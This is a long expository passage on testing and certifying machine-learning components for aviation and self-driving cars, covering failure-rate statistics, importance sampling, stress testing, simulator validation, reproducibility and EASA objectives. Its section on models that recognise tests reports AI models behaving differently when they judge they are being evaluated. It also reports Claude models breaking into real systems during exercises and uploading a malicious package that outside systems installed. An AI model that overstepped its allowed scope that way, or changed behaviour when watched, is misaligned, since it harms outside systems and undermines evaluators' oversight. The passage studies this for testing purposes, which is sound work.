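A learned world model is a network that generates the sensor data itself. It learns from recordings how a scene continues, so it can produce the images a camera would take after the car has left the recorded path. Abbaspour and colleagues name Sora 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos as examples. World models can produce scenes that nobody has filmed, but they are learned components too. If their training recordings contain few cars skidding on ice, a simulated skid may look convincing but be physically wrong.

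Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo flags poor driving on the road and feeds those scenes into a simulator, where its driving model continues to learn. Because the model learns from these scenes, they can no longer serve as an independent test.

### Counting failures in random runs

The plainest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios at random, as often as they occur in operation, and count the failures. If p is the true failure rate and N the number of runs, the expected number of failures is Np, and its standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the typical relative error:

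ε = √((1 − p) / (N·p)), so N ≈ 1 / (p·ε²) for small p

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes N = 1 / (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million simulation runs. That many runs produce about 100 failures, give or take 10. The 10% is one standard deviation, so the estimate will be off by more than 10% in about a third of cases. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, testers need about 384 million runs.

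The earlier rule for tests without failures gave only 3 million runs for the same rate, because it only sets an upper bound on the rate and does not estimate it. Three million failure-free runs show that the rate is below one in a million, but not whether it is one in two million or one in a billion.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 random runs of a commercial self-driving truck's planning software took just over 26 hours on one rented graphics processor, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years and cost about $1.6 million. A thousand processors would finish in eight weeks, but the developers would have to start again after every significant change to the software.

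### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of these runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let p₀(x) be the probability of scenario x in operation and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it. F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The importance-sampling estimate is:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p₀(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

A failure in a scenario that the testers draw 1,000 times too often therefore counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average because q cancels out:

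Σ q(x) · F(x) · p₀(x) / q(x) = Σ p₀(x) · F(x) = p

This holds only if q gives every failing scenario some chance of appearing.

Suppose that in one run out of 10,000 another car cuts in less than five metres ahead, and that 1% of these close cut-ins end in a collision. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. If the testers simulate only close cut-ins, 10,000 runs produce about 100 collisions, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is as accurate as one from 100 million random runs.

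The savings are smaller when nobody knows in advance which scenarios are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the cross-entropy method to find them. The method starts with normal traffic, picks out the most dangerous runs (usually 1% to 20%), changes q so that similar runs become more common, and repeats this several times. The team tested a driving network on a simulated motorway, where the other cars imitated drivers from recorded traffic. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, which is useful but far below the factor of 10,000 in the example.

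Subset simulation estimates the rate of rare failures in stages. Testers might first estimate the share of runs in which two cars come within 20 metres of each other, then the share of those in which the distance falls below 10 metres, and so on until a collision. The failure rate is the product of these shares, so six stages with a share of one in ten each give a rate of one in a million. If all runs were independent, estimating this rate with a relative error of 10% would take about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. In practice, testers create the runs for each later stage by modifying dangerous runs from the stage before. The resulting runs resemble one another, so more are needed.

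*From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers in industry said they already use similar techniques. The engineers named scenarios with many variables as a key limitation.

### Failures that the sampling misses

Importance sampling can give a precise but badly wrong answer. Suppose the car in the example also hits pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, in two of every million runs. The true failure rate is then three in a million, but testers who simulate only close cut-ins will still estimate one in a million, with a margin of error of 10%.

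Setting aside some runs for ordinary traffic makes the estimate right on average, but it rarely helps. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs show ordinary traffic, the chance that any of them includes a pedestrian collision is about 0.2%. In 99.8% of cases, none does, and the testers report one in a million with no reason to doubt it. In the remaining cases, a single collision with a weight of about 10 raises the estimate to one in a thousand.

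Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that an estimate of failure probability can be too low while its apparent error is small, even in a simple case with one normally distributed variable and a failure region at each end. If the testers sample around only one region, the estimate settles on that region's probability. In an experiment with two variables, a simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of two important regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, while the reported relative error was often below 5%. A version of subset simulation gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low.

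A more flexible version of the cross-entropy method, which could sample around two regions at once, performed well, but testers of a black box do not know how many regions there are. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three regions, where a method that rarely drew scenarios far from its current centre overlooked the third. Drawing distant scenarios more often helped. The researchers could confirm this because they had an answer from 100 million random samples, but testers of a driving system normally have no such answer.

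Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of an estimate. They sample scenarios, record which ones are safe, and assume that anything less extreme than a safe scenario is also safe. They count all remaining scenarios as failures. The limit is cautious but valid as long as the assumption holds. The assumption is plausible for braking, where a cut-in at ten metres is easier to handle than one at five. It is much less plausible for a detector, which may find an aircraft in dense haze but miss it in light haze because of the background.

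### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing does not try to estimate a rate. It looks for the most likely way for a run to end in failure. A learning algorithm controls everything in the simulation that is normally random, such as the wind, the sensor noise or the other pilot's manoeuvres. It receives a reward at every step and gradually learns which choices increase the total. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the reward has these parts:

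- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- at the end, a bonus if the run fails
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first part favours likely sequences of events. The penalty guides the search towards failures before it has found one, because a near miss scores better than a wide miss.

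Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. Several near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted, so the advice sent them back towards each other. With three aircraft, the search found that each could receive contradictory coordination messages from the other two, and all three would then follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

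The search can also compare two systems by looking for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions each way, it found 28 encounters that only ACAS X failed and 39 that only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. Developers could use the same method to look for cases where a retrained network fails and the previous version did not.

The search found no collision from the other 82 starting positions. Lee and colleagues note that this could mean either that no collision was possible or that the algorithm failed to find one. As with adversarial attacks on images, the strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on the search method.

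Warner and colleagues applied the method to the commercial truck. A car cut in ahead while the algorithm added errors to the position at which the truck perceived it. They also tried a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, which learned to produce dangerous sequences of errors. Both methods had 1,000 training runs before this comparison:

| Method | Runs | Share with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
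|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The algorithm was trying to cause collisions, so the 94.6% is not a failure rate. Its errors were extremely unlikely. The logarithm of their probability density averaged −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the collisions from the diffusion model. If these are natural logarithms, the densities differ by a factor of about 10^599. The diffusion model's collisions were about as likely as ordinary random runs, which makes them more useful even though they took more computation to find. Of the nine it found, five were failures of the planning software. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough.

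Adaptive stress testing also tended to find failures that all followed a similar pattern, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. Counting failures can therefore make a search look more thorough than it was. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives an example in which only four of 52 test scenarios were distinct, because the others differed only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

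The estimated probabilities can also be misleading, because the noise model treats the error at each time step as independent. It therefore gives a long run of errors in the same direction a probability close to zero. Real detectors can make the same mistake for several seconds, for example when a lorry hides a car, so a failure that the search rates as very unlikely may be quite common.

A search can find only the failures that its disturbances can produce. In this search, the truck always detected the other car, though possibly in the wrong place, so it could not find collisions caused by the detector missing the car entirely.

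### Comparing the simulator with reality

Warner and colleagues did not examine how their results relate to real driving. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises other studies for reporting failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. To provide such evidence, testers have to validate the simulator for its intended use.

To check a simulator, testers can start with matched runs. A car drives a scenario on a test track while instruments record its movements, the positions of all objects and the sensor data. The testers then recreate the scenario in the simulator and compare the results. If the simulated car needs 30 metres to stop and the real one needs 36, the simulator's model of the brakes or the road is wrong.

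Sensor data are harder to compare. A simulated image may look perfect to a person but lack the slight noise of a real camera, and a network may react to the difference. Testers also need to compare the component's errors on real and simulated data. Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether these errors match. Suppose a detector misses the aircraft in 2% of real images and 2% of the matching simulated ones, and the misses are unrelated. The results still agree in about 96% of pairs, because the detector usually succeeds in both. A more useful measure is the share of real misses that also occur in simulation, which is only 2% here.

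*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real results for a self-driving car. The researchers selected pedestrian scenarios from simulation and repeated them on a test track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

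This is a good result for finding faults, since well over half of the simulated failures were real. It is much weaker as evidence of safety, because about one in 15 of the tests that the car passed in simulation went wrong on the track. The experiment was small and the team chose the scenarios deliberately, so these percentages do not apply to other simulators or to ordinary traffic.

Artificial weather can be a weak point too, as Agnihotri and colleagues found with fog in street scenes.

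Regulators have developed frameworks for judging whether a simulator is credible. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles cover the whole chain of simulation tools: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, how competently people use them, and whether they suit the vehicle's ODD. Aviation has long had similar rules for pilot-training simulators, which must match flight-test data within set tolerances. A simulator that meets the aviation rules may still be unsuitable for testing a detector, because a pilot can learn from an image that would mislead a neural network.

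Matched runs cannot directly confirm a very low failure rate, because checking a simulated rate of one in a million on real roads would take the same 100 million runs that the simulation was meant to replace. Testers can compare the simulator with reality on ordinary runs and on failures that they provoke on purpose, but they must judge whether it is equally accurate for rare failures that nobody has seen in reality.

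### Errors in the assumed frequencies

Even a simulator with perfect physics needs to know how often each scenario occurs. Suppose there are several types of scenario, type s makes up a share w_s of real operation, and the component fails in a fraction F_s of such cases. The true failure rate is Σ w_s · F_s. If the testers assume shares v_s instead, their estimate approaches Σ v_s · F_s as the number of runs grows. The remaining error is:

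Σ (v_s − w_s) · F_s

The number of runs does not appear in this expression. If all failures come from close cut-ins, and these occur in three out of 10,000 runs instead of the assumed one, the estimate will be a third of the true value. A hundred million runs would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be centred on the wrong value. Importance sampling does not correct this, because every weight includes the assumed frequency p₀.

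Figures that Lee and colleagues quote for ACAS X show how much can depend on the choice of encounters. They give the share that ended in a near mid-air collision in three different sets:

| Set of encounters | Number | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% | 54% |

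The rate for ACAS X in the third set is more than 100 times the rate in the first. If these were plain random samples, the relative error due to chance would be only about 3%. The sets may well have served different purposes, so the figures do not contradict each other, but none of them can be used as a failure rate for ACAS X without stating which encounters it covers. The comparison with TCAS is more stable, since ACAS X did better in all three sets, although by varying amounts.

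O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their failure probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate how often different road conditions and driver behaviours occur. These frequencies are hardest to estimate for the rare scenarios where a good system is most likely to fail. If a type of cut-in is absent from 11,701 recorded cut-ins, it could still account for up to 1 in 3,900, by the earlier rule for tests without failures.

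For ODD parameters, Stefani and colleagues want developers to document the source of each assumed distribution and flag any parameter without one. Testers can also repeat the calculation with different plausible frequencies and report the range of results. They can do this by recalculating the weights, without rerunning the simulations.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing in simulation relies on a component behaving the same way in a test as in use. A detector may behave differently even though it has no notion of being tested. If all the simulated aircraft in its training data had unusually sharp edges, it may detect simulated aircraft easily and miss real ones. A language model can also infer from a description of its situation that it is probably being tested, and behave differently as a result.

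In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest models, gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. People did so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better.

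The opposite mistake is also possible. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

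During this incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described its surroundings as simulated. It clearly judged the evidence to be a sign of a real system for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

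Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger signs of a real system at the point where the model was about to settle on uploading the package, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never made the original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

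Anthropic later built a simulated version of the exercise for its usual safety tests. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake, correctly this time. Anthropic therefore cannot tell how often the newer models would do the same in a real system. The rates may also be too high because the software running the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour.

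The effect on a failure estimate can be written down in general terms. Let F_T be the failure rate when a model treats its situation as a test, F_R the rate when it treats the situation as real, and b the share of situations it takes for tests. The overall rate is:

b · F_T + (1 − b) · F_R

Suppose F_T is 0.1% and F_R is 5%. If the model recognises 95% of simulated runs as tests, the failure rate in simulation is about 0.35%. If it mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, the failure rate in use is about 4.8%, almost 14 times as high. If F_T and F_R were swapped, as for a model that is more reckless when it believes nothing is real, the simulation would make the model look worse than it is in use. Running more simulations does not correct the error in either case.

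Testers also have less evidence when the model recognises tests. Three thousand failure-free runs normally support a failure rate below 0.1%. If the model took 90% of them for tests, only 300 provide evidence about F_R, and the upper limit rises to 1%. Testers can calculate this limit only if they know which runs the model took for tests. The model's written reasoning gives some indication, but Anthropic warns that models do not always write down everything that influences their actions.

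## Repeating the training and the computation

A test score, a proof or a simulated failure rate describes one set of weights running on particular software and hardware. Developers often change these later, for example by retraining the model to correct a fault, compressing it for a smaller processor or installing a new version of a software library. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on how much the results change when someone repeats the training or the computation.

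Engineers can run the same model on the same input more than once and compare the outputs. They can also repeat the training with the same data and code and compare the resulting models. Another team can try to reproduce a published result with its own code and often its own data. Success in one does not guarantee success in the others. An aircraft detector may give the same output every time it processes a particular image, even though a second training run would produce a noticeably different detector.

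### Why two runs differ

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, to shuffle the examples and often to crop or mirror images. A computer generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so developers can repeat them by reusing the seed.

The seed does not control rounding, so a sum can still change with the order of the additions, as in the earlier example with 100,000,000 and 1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in many random orders gave 102 different totals, although the exact total was zero.

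A graphics processor divides a long sum among many cores. In some operations, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and can change from run to run. Running a language model does not normally involve such operations, but training one may. Library versions and hardware matter too. EASA and Daedalean note in their joint report that libraries often contain several implementations of the same operation and choose one to suit the hardware. Inspecting all this software is hardly practical, since TensorFlow, a common training framework, had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021. Under objective CM-01, EASA instead expects applicants to keep exact records of the datasets and of the tools that transformed the data.

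Rounding differences are tiny at first, but training amplifies them because each weight update builds on the previous one. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the starting weights made the trained networks differ about as much as changing all the random choices.

### Uniform stability

Objective LM-11 calls for an analysis of how sensitive the learning algorithm is to such changes. The best-known theoretical measure is uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff defined in 2002. Let ℓ(f, z) be the error of model f on example z, between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm A has uniform stability β if removing one training example never changes the error on any example by more than β:

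|ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D without zᵢ), z)| ≤ β for every training set D, every i and every z

A small β implies a small generalisation gap. Suppose developers replace one training example with a new one drawn from the same conditions, and retrain. The old example is now new to the model, so the model's average error on it equals its average error on new data. The replacement removes one example and adds another, which changes the error by at most 2β. Averaged over all training sets, the gap is therefore at most 2β. For a single training set of n examples, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that with probability at least 1 − p:

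E_out ≤ E_in + 2β + (4nβ + 1) · √(ln(1/p) / 2n)

With a million examples, 95% confidence and a β of one in a million, the margin is about 0.006. With a β of one in a thousand, it is 4.9, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Later bounds remain useful with a larger β, but for many deep networks β is as large as it can be.

To see why, take an algorithm that can fit any labels perfectly, as standard image networks did in the 2016 experiment with random labels. Train it without a certain photograph, and suppose the model classifies that photograph as a car. Now add the photograph to the training set with the label "dog" and retrain. The new model classifies it as a dog, so the error on this labelled example falls from 1 to 0, and β is 1. The example counts even if the label is absurd, because the definition covers every possible training set.

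Developers cannot measure β by experiment either. Retraining without one image can show that β is at least a certain size, but ruling out a larger value would require trying every training set. In practice, they have to measure average changes on realistic data instead.

### Retraining the model many times

For a practical test, developers might train the model 10 to 50 times and change only the seed. In further series, they resample the training data or deliberately alter some labels. One method that EASA mentions is bootstrapping, which draws a new training set at random from the old one and allows repeats. The developers then compare the models in pairs:

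d(f, g) = share of test inputs on which f and g give different answers

This comparison needs no labels and, like the image-by-image comparison in tests with noise, can show differences that don't appear in the average error. The runs that differ only in their seed provide a baseline. If new seeds alone cause 5% disagreement and correcting 100 labels also causes 5%, the corrections probably had little effect of their own.

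D'Amour, Heller and colleagues carried out the best-known study of this kind, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on the test set but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger classifier, that shared their training on 300 million images and differed only in the final training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy ± the standard deviation between models in percentage points. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C at its highest strength.

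| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

If the scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 models should be about 11 points apart. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which models would do better on corrupted ones.

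On average, two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16.0% of ordinary images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. These disagreements reveal a weakness in EASA's guidance on objective LM-08, which measures variance by how much the in-sample error varies. A set of models whose accuracy varies by 0.1 points looks very stable by that measure, even if any two of them disagree on one image in six.

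The biggest differences in the table occurred under severe corruptions, where ResNet-50 would be of little use anyway, and accuracy varied little under changes in brightness. In a test closer to practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Performance varied more across versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 of these photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the whole difference. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

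Language models can vary even more between training runs. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66%.

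In 2021, Picard trained a small image network with 10,000 different seeds and got accuracies from about 89.0% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10. Jordan showed in 2023 that most of this kind of variation comes from the limited size of the test set. Each network happens to get different borderline images right, and they would all score nearly the same on unlimited similar images. Choosing the seed with the best test score therefore mostly selects for luck. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly found that chance could explain the differences on ordinary ImageNet, but not those on ObjectNet. The seed seems to have little effect on average accuracy in ordinary conditions, but it can greatly affect individual answers and accuracy in unusual conditions.

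### Evidence for a retrained model

Suppose the aircraft detector misses white aircraft in haze, and its developers add images of such aircraft and retrain it. Even if the test score stays the same, the new model may miss aircraft that the old one found. Developers can find these new failures by comparing the two models' results on each image.

Evidence gathered on the old model does not transfer to the new one. A proof applies only to the exact weights the tool analysed, and a simulated encounter may end differently with the new model. Checks on the old part of the dataset remain valid, as does evidence about the simulator's physics.

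EASA similarly distinguishes between changing the training framework and changing the hardware. If an applicant updates a model with a newer version of its training framework, all the training and implementation objectives apply again (LM-01 to LM-15 and IMP-01 to IMP-11), but EASA expects no new data collection or labelling. If the applicant only moves the trained model to new hardware, the evidence for LM-01 to LM-15 still counts and only the implementation objectives apply again. In both cases, the applicant must also repeat the final checks that verification is complete.

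Repeated training can support only a weak claim about future models. If 50 models trained with different seeds all meet a requirement, the formula for tests without failures gives 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of further training runs would produce a model that fails it. With ten models, the limit is 26%. Both limits hold only if the data and settings stay the same, but developers usually retrain in order to change them.

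### Conversion and compression

A model can change without retraining when developers convert it for the aircraft's hardware. They first remove the parts that only training needs, then translate the network into a format that the target software can read. EASA and Daedalean explain that this can alter the outputs, because two frameworks may treat the edges of an image differently, use different default settings or encode the input differently. Ideally, the original and converted models would return the same output for every input, but different rounding on the two platforms can make that impossible.

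Compression changes the model more. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, while small processors often work faster with 8-bit integers. Quantisation converts one into the other. For a range of values centred on zero, the basic formula is:

Q(x) = x / s, rounded to the nearest integer, with s = (maximum − minimum) / 255

If the weights lie between −1 and 1, s is about 0.0078. A weight of 0.5 becomes the integer 64, which stands for 0.502. But if a single weight of 10 widens the range to between −10 and 10, s rises to 0.078, and every weight smaller in magnitude than about 0.039 becomes zero.

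The neurons' outputs need a range too. In static quantisation, developers run a sample of data through the network and set the range from the outputs. If a neuron's highest output in the sample was 8 and an image with a low sun produces 12, the converted network may cut the value to 8. The sample, like the test set, therefore has to cover the ODD. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the range for each input, which takes extra computation. Developers can also simulate the rounding during training, so that the network adapts to it and the usual tests show the remaining loss of accuracy.

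Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little to performance, often with further training afterwards. A neuron that matters only for white aircraft in haze may contribute little on average, so pruning may remove it. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruned and quantised image networks could keep almost the same overall accuracy while losing much more accuracy on certain classes and unusual images.

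EASA treats compression that may affect behaviour as part of learning. Under LM-06, applicants document it and assess its effects before they verify the trained model. Later transformations must leave behaviour unchanged within stated tolerances. EASA names quantisation under LM-06 but also allows a change to fixed-point arithmetic at the later stage, so the tolerances largely decide where a particular change belongs. Five further objectives cover the result:

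| Objective | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| IMP-06 | Verifies that no transformation has harmed the model's required properties |
| IMP-07 | Assesses differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the inference model |
| IMP-08 | Measures the inference model's performance on the test set |
| IMP-09 | Verifies its stability throughout the ODD |
| IMP-10 | Verifies its robustness in adverse conditions |

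EASA expects IMP-06 to require special methods, such as formal proof. IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the properties on the target hardware. The guidance on IMP-10 lists edge cases and inputs outside the distribution but, unlike the guidance on LM-13, does not mention adversarial cases. An applicant would still be wise to repeat the adversarial tests, because adversarial inputs exploit fine details of a network that conversion may change.

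### Identical prompts at zero temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so identical prompts should produce identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at this setting and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so one different token can alter the rest of the text.

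The same request to a language model can give different results mainly because servers process requests from several users together, in batches whose size varies with demand. Engineers had often blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last bit. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers. For a single request, two cores may share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core may handle whole requests and add a, b, c and d in turn. The rounding differs, although the user's request is the same. A fixed seed does not prevent this, because it controls only the random choice of tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

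The remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced the amount of text a server can produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why operators largely confine the method to debugging and verification.

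Zhao and colleagues reduced the slowdown by processing each prompt alone and then filling every batch up to a fixed size. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with the earlier remedy and 32.6 with their method. The method suits busy servers but wastes computation when there are few requests. They checked it with 32 prompts on each of three models, but generated at most eight tokens per prompt. This check is weak evidence, because the answers about Feynman did not diverge until the 103rd token. Their mathematical proof is stronger support, and it depends on how each operation behaves when a request moves within a batch.

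The guarantee does not cover different hardware, software versions or number formats. Spreading a model over a different number of processors can also change its answers, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a cause of differing answers that remains even when requests run one at a time. Servers reuse stored results for text they have already processed, which changes how many tokens they compute together. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also report the software and its settings.

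These differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another calculates the changes to its weights, and the two programs round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when this mismatch was left uncorrected. Training went smoothly when the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two calculations identical.

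A detector's computation is much easier to repeat exactly if it always processes one image at a time on its own hardware, because the batch size never changes. However, EASA warns that graphics processors can behave in ways its existing hardware guidance does not cover, including non-deterministic pipelining.

### Reproducing published results

Applicants often rely on methods from research papers. Rerunning the original code confirms that it produces the published numbers, but it also repeats any mistakes. Rerunning the civil-war studies with data leakage would have produced the same inflated results. An independent team that writes its own code and collects its own data is more likely to notice such a problem.

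Independent reproduction often fails. In 2019, Raff reported trying to implement 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeding with 63.5% of them. When a reproduction fails, an applicant should test the method on its own data before relying on it. The published result may still be correct, because the paper may omit a necessary detail.

### Repeatability and safety

A perfectly repeatable detector that misses a white aircraft in haze will miss it every time. Fixing the seed can also hide a weakness in the training process: if that seed happens to produce a good model, developers never see that other seeds produce worse ones. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference for language models, and there is good reason to keep some variation at least in testing. If a chatbot samples its words at random in service, a test at zero temperature cannot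 show how often it would give a dangerous answer.

However, investigators need to reproduce a failure before they can explain it. Suppose a component fails on a particular input in eight runs out of 1,000, as often as the rarer birthplace appeared. Replaying the recorded input once would have a 0.8% chance of reproducing the failure, and investigators would need about 370 replays for a 95% chance. After a correction, they would need about as many replays without a failure to be 95% confident that it had become rarer. If the computation is exactly repeatable, one replay is enough in both cases.

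For such a replay, the manufacturer must keep the inference model, its software and hardware, and a recording of the inputs. The replay doesn't require retraining, but investigators need to retrain if they suspect that certain training images caused the fault and want to see what happens without them. One new run is not enough to test this, because removing any images may change the model as much as a new seed would. Investigators have to compare several models trained with the images and several trained without them.

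If an exact repetition of the training produces the same weights, it shows only that the manufacturer's records of the data, code and settings are complete enough to rebuild the model. For LM-07, an applicant could combine one such repetition with a series of runs that use different seeds, to show how much the model depends on chance.

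## Experience in operation

Tests, proofs and simulations depend on an advance description of the operating conditions. A component in service encounters real conditions as often as they actually occur, including any its developers did not anticipate. It also works among pilots, drivers or doctors who react to what it does, and a commercial fleet can cover far more miles than a test budget would allow. However, failures without consequences, such as failing to detect an aircraft that passes at a safe distance, usually go unnoticed.

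### One failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours reasonable, although it looks extreme. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates about 100 million flight hours. A system that just meets the limit then has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails this way is higher.

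Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer had no reason beforehand to favour any failure rate λ over another. The chance of such a run is e^(−λt₀), so the observer now weights each rate in proportion to it. The chance of a further t hours without failure is the weighted average of e^(−λt), with λ running from zero to infinity:

∫ t₀ · e^(−λt₀) · e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

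After 1,000 hours without failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. To have an even chance of running another billion, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing, but one with ten inputs a second, like a flight control system, would still need 1.1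 million years.

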